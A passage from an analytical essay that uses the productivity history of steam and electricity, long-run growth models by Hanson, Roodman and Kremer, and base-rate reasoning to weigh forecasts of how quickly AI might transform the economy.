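| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

At these rates, steam had directly raised output per worker by about 5 percent by 1850, eighty years after Watt's patent, and by about 21 percent by 1910. In the 2004 published version of the paper, Crafts places the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

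The gains came mainly after 1830 because Britain had so little steam power before then. Engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital in 1830, so even a dramatic improvement in them would barely have moved the national average. Engines also improved little before 1830. A horsepower cost a typical Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and because other prices fell over that period, steam power became more expensive in real terms. Many users kept using water power because it was cheaper. After 1830, railways gave steam a large new use almost at once, and high-pressure engines cut the yearly cost of a horsepower to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

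These figures may still understate steam's effect because they leave out spillovers, which are gains elsewhere in the economy that an invention makes possible but its owners aren't paid for. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had grown up around canals before the railways. He thinks they may have been much larger after 1850, as better engines helped industry concentrate in cities and steamships made trade cheaper. Including spillovers would therefore make steam's effect look larger and even later.

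An economy that gets its energy from wood and horse fodder needs more land whenever it needs more energy. Coal and steam reduced this dependence, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth of output during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land. Crafts's method accounts for the cost of a horsepower, but not for Britain's ability to keep adding horsepower without running out of land.

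The figures may also overstate steam's importance, because they measure what the engines contributed without subtracting what people would have done without them. Crafts's earlier paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002), reports an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that Britain's income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never improved the engine, because mill owners would have used Newcomen engines and water wheels instead. A similar calculation for the railways in 1850 gives a little under 2 percent.

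Steam was only one of several new technologies. Output per worker grew 0.78 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, and Crafts attributes 0.46 percentage points of that to cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways together. Writers who use "the steam engine" as shorthand for the Industrial Revolution credit one machine with the effects of all of them. Crafts thinks it "surely misconceived" to explain nineteenth-century growth mainly by steam.

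### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

Electricity had a shorter delay, and for a different reason. The economist Paul David made it the standard comparison for why computers had spread widely without a visible effect on productivity statistics. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a later newsletter post, repeats his figures for the turn of the century. About twenty years after Edison's light bulb, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines.

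*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the power system that factories had to change. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, work could stop in the whole building. The first factory owners to buy electric motors put them where the engine had been and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This saved some fuel and let the mill draw power from a river some distance away, but the weavers worked much as before.

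Owners next gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The large gains came with the last step, when every machine got its own motor. Ceilings no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so factories could be light, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and could change one department without stopping the others. By 1929 motors supplied about 78 percent of the power that drove machinery.

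David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show that the benefit arrived abruptly. For about three decades, output in American manufacturing had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital going into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 percent a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. They attribute this only partly to the electric motor. Power from the new regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices, and employers had to get more out of each worker. An investment boom paid for new buildings.

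The owners who waited were being sensible, because their steam-era factories still worked and a better design alone was no reason to tear one down. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), David accordingly advises patience with the computer, but he also stresses that such a transition depends on circumstances and on what came before. People tend to omit that qualification when they reduce the study to a rule that new technology takes forty years.

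### Whether the delays have shortened

The forty years run from the first commercial power stations to the productivity surge of the 1920s. Crafts compares them with about eighty years for steam, counted from Watt's engine. Steam was also slower to spread. British steam power took 61 years from Watt's patent to match water power, while American factories got more than half of their power from electric motors about 36 years after a motor first drove a machine in one of them, in 1883.

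Information technology seems to have been faster still. Computers, software and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, when economists were complaining that they couldn't see any effect. Steam added less than that in Britain even at its peak. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers so soon, and in the 2002 paper he concludes that the wait for a significant gain in productivity has shortened over time. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) cautiously infers that AI may affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though not necessarily as much as optimists expect.

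The trend is less certain than it sounds, because it depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Steam took eighty years, or almost 140 if counted from Newcomen's engine. Companies and governments could buy electronic computers from about 1951, but the large acceleration came only in the late 1990s, when information technology's contribution rose to about 1.8 points a year. That lag is 45 years, slightly longer than electricity's, but only 25 if counted from the microprocessor of 1971. AI could likewise be dated from the first research programs of the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

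Comparisons of how much each technology contributed have a similar problem. Crafts credits electricity with 0.54 points a year in the United States between 1899 and 1929, compared with 0.24 for British steam between 1830 and 1860. But the electricity figure includes 0.24 points from spillovers, which he left out of the steam figure. Without them, electricity contributed 0.30, less than the 0.38 he later estimated for steam between 1850 and 1870. The evidence that electricity contributed sooner than steam is therefore stronger than the evidence that it contributed more.

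### The people who bore the cost

National averages don't show how badly some workers suffered. Kishtainy describes how machine weaving ruined hand weavers in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester, many of whom survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day. New technology also created jobs for engineers, machine technicians and later telephone operators, especially in the second half of the century, but this did little for a weaver who was already fifty in 1850. The gains and losses went to different people, often of different generations.

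The weavers were an extreme case of a wider pattern in the early Industrial Revolution, when output per worker rose but the buying power of wages stagnated. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period of stagnation Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845.

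Historians disagree about the cause. A common explanation is that the owners of capital took most of the gains from the new machines. Bouscasse and colleagues instead blame rapid population growth, which pushed wages down as it had in earlier centuries. They argue that workers would have been worse off without the new technology, and Crafts agrees that it let Britain feed and employ many more people without a fall in living standards. Harley adds that competition among British exporters passed much of their gain to overseas customers through lower prices. The relative price of a standard piece of cotton cloth fell by about four fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s.

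The period's relevance as a warning about AI depends on which explanation is right. If owners kept the gains because machines replaced workers, the same could happen again, but if the cause was population growth in a country short of land, it has no obvious counterpart in rich countries today. The explanations can all be partly true, and under any of them the weavers' skill had lost its value, regardless of the national average.

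The weavers also show that a technology can ruin the people in one trade while the economy as a whole hardly speeds up. Around the time they lost their living, steam was raising annual growth in output per worker by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, too little to notice without statistics that did not yet exist. So expecting AI to spread at the pace of steam or electricity is no reason to expect that everyone will have time to adjust.

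### Fast for a millennium, slow for a career

Whether this change counts as rapid depends on the period it is compared with. It was very fast relative to the previous three thousand years: world output per person had stayed within a narrow range since ancient times, then rose more than thirtyfold in two centuries. Steam's effect on output was much slower relative to a working life. By Crafts's rates, steam added less than 1 percent to the output of the average British worker between 1785 and 1830, roughly the length of a career. Someone who worked through those years could have retired without ever depending on an engine. A worker who started in 1830 and stopped in 1875 saw the railway network grow from a single major line to one that reached most of the country, and steam power increase more than tenfold. Even over those years, steam directly added only about 13 percent to output per worker.

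The steam engine therefore solidly supports the first premise of the case for rapid change, that technology has sometimes broken with the past. A forecaster in 1750 who assumed that "nothing ever happens" would have had thousands of years of evidence, and would have been nearly right about the next fifty years but badly wrong about the next two hundred. The history of steam does not support a prediction that AI will overturn most people's lives within ten years. That prediction depends on the third premise, that AI would act faster.

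Steam also has limits as a precedent for opponents of the claim, because much of its delay came from the engine itself, which burned too much coal, weighed too much and for thirty years got no cheaper to run. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. A long wait for a machine that barely improved is weak evidence about AI, which improves every few months. Electricity is a better precedent for opponents, because its delay came largely from buildings, investment and habits of work, which can hold back a technology that already works well.

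The next transition could be faster than the earlier ones. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took about two hundred, so industry spread at least ten times as fast. A third transition that sped up by the same factor would take twenty years or less, well within one career.

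## Whether economic growth speeds up over the long run

World output has grown by a few percent a year within living memory, which is exceptionally fast by the standards of the past ten thousand years. Some writers conclude that another acceleration would continue the long-run trend instead of breaking it. According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), yearly growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took thousands of years and the second took hundreds, so a third, to 30 percent, might take only decades. Davidson calls growth above 30 percent a year explosive.

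Growth has not kept accelerating as those dates, taken literally, would suggest. The rise to 0.3 percent took about 6,400 years and the rise to 3 percent about 500, a thirteenth as long. If the next rise had shortened in the same proportion, it would have taken about forty years, and explosive growth would have arrived by around 1950. Instead, growth stopped accelerating soon after that.

Economic growth looks steady in a chart that starts in 1950 but accelerating in one that starts in 5000 BC, as Karnofsky shows in *This Can't Go On*. Davidson gives weight to both the recent figures and the long series, relying more on the recent figures for the near future, because they are better, and more on the long series for the distant future.

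### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides history into growth modes, long periods with a roughly steady growth rate, and fits them to estimates of world output over two million years. In the simpler version of the model, world output is the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing economy can be too small to notice for a long time before it overtakes the others. Hanson prefers a version with an extra number for each changeover that sets how sudden it is. By this estimate, farming took over from hunting suddenly, which makes sense if they competed for the same land and labor. Industry took over gradually, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and better industry supplied farms.

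| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred version, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 from hunting to farming and about 140 from farming to industry. Hanson gets a third ratio, about 150, by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, in which maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next mode in which the world economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

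To estimate when this might happen, Hanson assumes that the industrial mode will multiply output by about as much as an earlier mode did. Using the two human modes for comparison, he gets 1976 and 1996, which had both passed by the time he revised the paper. Using brain growth, he gets 2072. When he counts the doublings another way, the dates are 2067, 2075 and 2120.

There are too few cases to support a precise forecast. Only two of the three ratios come from economies, and the answer depends heavily on the version of the model. The simple sum gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message announcing the work, gave a range of one month to four years. Hanson also checked what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century, while the simple sum predicted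 35-fold and the version he prefers predicted 22-fold.

The data, from the economist Brad DeLong, also contain a large assumption. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three quarters of modern spending goes to kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four, a choice he describes as somewhat arbitrary. This adds two doublings of output to the industrial era.

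Hanson's preferred version has also done poorly since he published it. It puts the world in the middle of a slow transition to the full industrial rate, at which output would double every 6.3 years, or grow by almost 12 percent a year. But *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Growth shows no sign of approaching 12 percent. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

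### A single accelerating curve

Other writers see one process behind the whole record. The economist Michael Kremer made the classic case for this in 1993. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so when they learned to produce more food, the population grew. A larger population included more people who might think of an improvement, and a good idea could raise output everywhere, because a farmer can copy a better plow design without taking it away from its inventor. The added output then supported more people, who had more ideas.

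David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, uses a simple example to show why such a loop speeds up. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Another generation would bring each input to 42 and output to 1,764. If technology had never improved, output would only have doubled each generation.

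Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman's model of world output expresses this in one equation:

*g* = *s* · *y*ᴮ

Here *g* is the growth rate, *y* is output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, the economy grows at the same rate whatever its size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Roodman's estimate of *B* for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55.

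With that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes about 0.68 times as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 683, the third 467 and the tenth 32. All the doublings together take

1,000 × (1 + 0.683 + 0.683² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 3,150 years.

The first ten take about 3,080 of those years, and the infinitely many that remain would fit into the last 70, so output would become infinite on a definite date.

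This problem had come up before in population forecasts. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The exact day was a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after the article came out, and had fallen by half by 2020.

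Roodman hoped that allowing for chance in the model would make infinite output less certain. He added random shocks, which stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, a very good fit. Chance greatly affects when growth takes off. In one simulated history it explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. But when the simulations start from actual output in 2019, nearly all reach infinite output this century, with a median date of 2047.

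Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, because the time new inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out. He reads the result as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and may shoot up or collapse. In a related simulation, he added natural resources that growth can deplete, and output soared and then crashed. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, and they likewise expect a change to some new kind of behavior around then.

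Roodman's own tests are evidence against the idea that growth followed a single smooth process. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the model to data up to the previous date, and output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, output would be that high at all three dates about one time in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

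AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) uses a cruder method and reaches the opposite conclusion. It plots the doubling time of output against its size, with both on logarithmic scales, and finds the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend. Roodman's test is the stronger evidence, because a scale that covers thousands of years of doubling times makes a large deviation look small, and AI Impacts says it has no considered view on the question.

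### The trouble with ancient data

All of these models depend on figures for times when almost nobody kept records. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC apparently came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Estimates of world output before the modern era are mostly such population figures multiplied by a subsistence income, so Roodman's and Hanson's models have the same weakness.

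Whether growth appears to have accelerated can depend on a small change in one population estimate. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. Johansen and Sornette put the population at about 300 million two thousand years ago and say it took more than 1,600 years to reach 600 million. With those numbers, population doubled about every 1,600 years from the start of farming until the seventeenth century, with no acceleration. But historians can't reliably tell whether there were 300 million people two thousand years ago or 200 million. If there were 200 million, the doubling time fell from about 1,770 years before that date to about 1,040 years after it.

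Garfinkel estimated Kremer's version of the equation, which uses population instead of output, with only data from before 1700. His estimates of *B* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both steady growth and substantial acceleration. When he gave longer intervals more weight, *B* was clearly above zero, but mostly because of one data point, for the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Adding data from after 1700 doesn't resolve the question, because the same method would give a *B* above zero even if population hadn't grown at all before 1700 and had grown at a steady 2 percent ever since. A good fit over the whole record therefore shows that growth is faster now than it used to be, which nobody disputes, but not that it sped up throughout the period.

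His alternative is a phase transition, in which something removed a barrier to growth around the time of the Industrial Revolution and growth moved to a higher level. This is closer to what most economic historians believe, and it better explains why industry began in Britain. China was about as advanced and had some thirty times as many people, so if population were the main source of new ideas, industry would more likely have begun there. North and South Korea show how much institutions can matter. For much of their history, South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's, a difference that population size can't explain.

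The best evidence for Kremer's theory comes from five regions that had little or no contact with one another for thousands of years. Kremer ranked them by their population in 10,000 BCE and by their technology in 1500, and the two orders matched exactly, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But Davidson notes that the largest region, Eurasia, also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could have helped it develop farming sooner whatever its population.

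Roodman replied in the comments under Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer found, when the important question is whether *B* is above 0. With any positive value, each doubling is shorter than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. Requiring *B* to equal 1 was therefore too strict a test of the theory, but the ancient data can't rule out a *B* of zero either.

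In a comment, Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 AD are too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate modes, and because growth clearly sped up gradually between 1500 and the twentieth century, where the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a phase transition could easily take a few centuries. He added that growth after 1500 had an unusual boost from American crops such as potatoes and maize, which could grow on poor land in Europe and China.

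A more recent paper, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), finds that population first grew at a steady rate, doubling about every 1,400 years, then gradually began to accelerate, and shifted to a much steeper curve around 1700. An earlier summary of the research by Yakovenko attributes that shift to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. The finding partly supports both sides, since it includes both slow acceleration and a break, but it relies on the same kind of estimates for ancient times.

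The dispute matters less for forecasts than one might expect. If growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, it could jump again, and Garfinkel thinks a forecaster who knew only this much should give more than even odds to at least one more jump. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, says his case for a possible explosion would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate growth modes, but his conclusions would still look about right. The timing is much less certain under a theory of jumps, though, because two jumps thousands of years apart provide almost no evidence about whether the next will come this century, whereas a curve can be extended to a date. Christiano reads the record as "maybe, maybe not", which he considers enough to undermine a strong presumption that the future will be like the recent past.

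### Why growth stopped accelerating

Any theory that economic growth speeds up over the long run has to explain why the acceleration stopped. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since around 1900, with no upward trend. The growth rate of total world output rose until about 1960, when it reached as much as 5 percent a year, and has since fallen. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, a 2019 post by Scott Alexander, plots the doubling time of the world economy over thousands of years. The doubling time falls along a fairly straight line until around 1960, then stops falling. If extended, the line would reach infinite growth in the early twenty-first century.

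A commenter objected that the shape of this graph depends on an arbitrary choice of reference year. Alexander measures time as years before 2020, which spreads the latest points far apart. With 2100 as the reference year, those points bunch together and a straight line nearly passes through them. Alexander replied that Christiano's version, which uses the size of the economy instead of the date, shows the same bend. The slowdown also appears in Roodman's tests, which don't depend on how anyone draws a graph.

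Alexander's explanation, which Davidson develops in more detail, is that people broke the loop by having fewer children. Until the late nineteenth century, extra output fed a larger population. Then people in richer countries chose smaller families as they became better off, a change called the demographic transition. Birth rates there began falling around 1880, and world population growth peaked in the 1960s. Extra output now went into higher incomes, education and machines, but as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things." Growth leveled off first in the countries where birth rates fell first, which fits this explanation.

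One objection is that growth hasn't increased since 1880, even though the world has nearly six times as many people and far more of them are researchers. Davidson's answer is that ideas get harder to find. If each 1 percent improvement in technology takes more research than the one before, the number of researchers must grow just to keep progress steady. Davidson considers it about 75 percent likely that this explains the steady growth of modern times. The explanation also implies that growth will slow as population growth does, unless something other than people, such as AI, can do the research.

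Other causes may have contributed. The economic historian Anton Howes, also commenting on Garfinkel's post, points out that an invention's effect on total growth depends on the size of the sector that uses it. Recent improvements in farming and manufacturing have been very large, but those sectors are now such a small part of rich economies that the gains barely affect total growth.

Accounting for the slowdown also makes the dates from Roodman's model later. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that the model's predictions are based on the size of the economy and not on its recent growth rate. The model's median prediction for 2020 is 7 percent growth, although the average over the previous twenty years was about 3.5 percent and the richest economies were growing at about 2 percent. In the model, the growth rate doubles each time output grows about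 3.5-fold, which takes longest when growth is slow. Starting from 7 percent therefore leaves out the slowest doublings. The model's median date for 30 percent growth is 2043. When Davidson starts it from 3.5 percent instead, the date moves to about 2075, and when he starts it from 2 percent, to 2110 or later.

Davidson doesn't claim that these adjusted versions are correct, but he would give them more weight than the original. They still assume that extra output produces extra people, which stopped being true long ago. A forecast of explosive growth therefore needs a reason, beyond the historical curve, to think that the loop will start working again.

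### Steady growth as the alternative

The slowdown makes steady growth look like a better default than it did in 1960. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues that we should expect growth to be at least exponential, and cites long-lasting examples such as Moore's law. In the most recent survey Davidson could find of economists' forecasts to 2100, the average forecast was for output per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year. Every respondent thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't ask about explosive growth.

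Steady growth has less support in economic theory than its record suggests. Many standard forecasts assume that technology improves at a constant rate. In models that try to explain technological progress, growth usually stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value. If it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades away. Models can avoid this problem by having a steadily growing population drive progress, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. Davidson came to think it more likely that the steady growth since 1900 is a passing phase, which could give way to faster or slower growth.

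Karnofsky argues that it must be a passing phase, because the galaxy is too small for it to continue. At 2 percent a year, output doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times as large as today. A high estimate of the mass of the Milky Way, divided by the mass of a hydrogen atom, gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. People couldn't get beyond the galaxy's outer regions in 8,200 years without traveling faster than light. So each atom within reach would have to support several economies the size of today's entire world economy. At 3 percent, closer to the current world rate, the same point would come after about 5,500 years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation about energy. If its use grew by 2.3 percent a year, people would need the entire output of the Sun within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

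The main objection is that economic value can grow without using more matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers with absurdly generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach even that level after about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is slightly higher because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) If growth continued for another 1,200 years or so, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

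Karnofsky accepts that this doesn't prove 2 percent growth can't last ten thousand years, but it does make that very hard to believe. Someone who expects it only because it is the current trend is relying on a trend about two centuries old. The argument therefore succeeds against the idea that steady growth is permanent, but few people who expect an ordinary 2050 believe that. They need the trend to last only a few more decades, and on Karnofsky's figures it could last another eighty centuries. If it were equally likely to end in any of them, the chance of it ending in this one would be a little over 1 percent.

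The argument also doesn't favor an acceleration over other endings. Karnofsky says growth could fade away, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could speed up until it reached its limits. An acceleration would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit of several of today's world economies per atom within about 250 years. He doubts that a gradual slowdown is the most likely ending, because the long-run chart shows growth speeding up. But that chart mostly covers the centuries when extra output still led to extra people. With population growth now slowing, the theory that explains the past acceleration predicts a slowdown, unless AI or something else can do the inventing that a growing population once did.

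## Which past events AI should be compared with

The long record of growth is consistent with both another acceleration and a slowdown, so people who forecast AI's effects also look at similar past events. They group these events into a reference class and count how often each outcome occurred. *Inside vs. outside view*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this method, the outside view, with the inside view, in which a forecaster reasons from the details of the problem. For example, a builder can estimate how long a new house will take by adding up the hours for every task, which is the inside view, or by checking how long the last fifty houses took, which is the outside view.

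The outside view works best with many cases. An insurer can group drivers by age, car or town, then use thousands of claims to check which grouping best predicts accidents. Nobody can run that check for AI, which arrives only once. A wide class of past events provides many cases, but most have little in common with AI, and limiting the class to closer matches may leave only one or two, so the choice of class often decides the answer.

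### Four candidate classes

The widest class is heavily promoted technologies, which share AI's bold promises and rush of investment. There is no agreed list, but there must be hundreds, and even those that work as promised rarely change how fast the economy grows. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that even radical nanotechnology would only make capital much cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) expect no growth explosion from fusion power either, even if it becomes cheap. A forecaster who uses this class should expect AI to be a useful product at most. But heavy promotion is weak evidence about the technology itself, and investors also made extravagant bets on railways and the internet.

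General-purpose technologies are a much smaller class. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, counts about half a dozen in modern times, including electricity, fossil fuel energy, motorized machinery and transportation, telecommunications and digital computing. Like them, AI is useful across most industries. If it follows their pattern, it should bring large benefits over decades and problems that societies can manage. ITIF doubts that AI will have even as much impact as electricity. It treats AI as the latest stage of digital computing because AI's main ideas go back to the 1930s and 1940s.

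The age of the ideas is weak evidence for gradual effects. ITIF attributes the recent progress to training data and computing power that only recently became available, and old ideas can have sudden effects once the missing inputs arrive. ITIF also uses its list of technologies to predict continuity, but the list includes fossil fuels and motorized machinery, which were central to the Industrial Revolution, the largest break in recorded history.

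Changes of growth mode are rarer still. Hanson counts two in human history, the arrival of farming and of industry, and notes that fire, writing, computers and plastics barely changed the growth rate of their era. He thinks human-level AI could cause a third because it would relieve the shortage of human time and attention, which affects every industry. Wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries. If AI did cause a third change, and growth sped up as much as it did in the first two, the world economy would double within weeks.

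The last candidate is the arrival of a new kind of intelligent being, and the human species is the only clear example. Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison when they say that AI would be more like a new species than a new tool. It suggests the most drastic outcome of the four, since humans took control of most of the planet from every other animal, but it provides almost no information about timing. One arrival in about four billion years of life would give odds of roughly 1 in 40 million per century, which is no guide to AI because engineers work much faster than evolution.

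Whether AI belongs in this class is also unclear. In 2008 Hanson thought that scanning and simulating a human brain was the most likely way to reach human-level AI within a century. Such machines would be more like additional people than a new species, and he expected them to trade and work with everyone else. Developers have since built capable AI by training it on data instead, so his reason for expecting machines to resemble people no longer applies directly.

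These classes overlap, so AI could belong to more than one. Steam power was a much-promoted technology and a general-purpose technology, and it helped bring about a change of growth mode.

### Two changes in 120 centuries

Even after choosing a class, a forecaster has to decide how to count. Suppose the class is changes of growth mode, and the question is how likely another one is in the next century. In its general form, Laplace's rule of succession says that after *S* successes in *T* trials, the chance of a success in the next trial is

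(*S* + 1) / (*T* + 2).

The added numbers amount to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keep the rule from giving a chance of zero to anything that has never happened. Farming began about 120 centuries ago, and there have been two changes of growth mode since, counting farming itself. The rule gives

(2 + 1) / (120 + 2) = 3/122 ≈ 2.5 percent per century.

Now count time in doublings of the economy instead. Hanson counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten in the industrial era up to 2008, or 26 in all. With two changes in 26 doublings, the chance of another during the next doubling is 3/28, or about 11 percent. At 3 percent annual growth, a century contains about four doublings. Each one that passes without a change slightly lowers the chance for the next, so the chance that all four pass without one is

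25/28 × 26/29 × 27/30 × 28/31 ≈ 0.65.

That leaves a 35 percent chance of a change within the century. The starting date makes a large difference too:

| Unit of time | Start of the record | Units so far | Chance of a change in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | Two million years ago | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Centuries | Start of farming | 120 | 2.5% |
| Doublings | Two million years ago | 26 | 35% |
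| Doublings | Start of farming | 17 | 47% |

All four estimates use the same two events and the same rule, but the highest is about 3,000 times the lowest. The uneventful hunting era makes up nearly all of the human past when measured in centuries, but only about a third when measured in doublings of the economy, because hunters took two million years to double their economy nine times.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, fix a related problem. They imagine two seismologists who have observed a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 percent. The shorter the trials, the closer the answer comes to one half. Sevilla and Erdil replace the rule with a formula for the chance of no event in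 the next *t* years, after *S* events in *T* years:

(1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1)

This gives the same answer whether one counts years or centuries. For two changes in 120 centuries, it again gives a 2.5 percent chance of a change in the next century. They add that an event should not count if someone chose to start the record with it. For example, if a record starts with farming, leaving farming out lowers the estimate from 2.5 to about 1.6 percent, or from 47 to 34 percent when time is counted in doublings.

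The formula doesn't determine whether to count years or doublings, which are not in a fixed ratio. A hunter economy took about 250,000 years to double, while an industrial economy takes 15 to 25. Choosing between them requires a theory of what causes the changes. If the changes come from experiments and inventions, doublings are the better measure, because a larger economy makes more attempts every year. If they depend on political accidents or slow changes in institutions, years may be better.

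The same kind of calculation can also support skepticism. Erdil and Besiroglu measure the past by how much growth has sped up. They estimate that the growth rate has risen about thirtyfold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, since the farming era, and one new obstacle appeared during that rise, the slowdown in population growth. At one obstacle per 1.5 orders of magnitude, the formula gives a 40 percent chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure after examining specific obstacles such as land and energy, which they find leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold.

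People disagree even about how many past events AI could be compared with. In the discussion under *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post on LessWrong, Erdil defends the view that farming and industry each began a distinct phase. A critic cites estimates that the British economy grew 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, several times as fast as a typical farming society, and asks whether the shift to industry had happened by 1476. Erdil dates the start of the shift to the early seventeenth century but concedes that the figures favor a smoother account and that the picture is less clear than he had thought. If industry was part of a continuous acceleration, farming is the only sudden change left to compare AI with.

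Brian Holtz, another commenter, doubts that two transitions in human history can support any law about when the next will come. Erdil replies that we can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that a forecast needs some model. He is right that steady growth is also an assumption. But a model with two data points can do little more than rule out extreme confidence, and the table above shows that even this conclusion is weak when people can choose how to measure time.

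### When specific evidence outweighs the record

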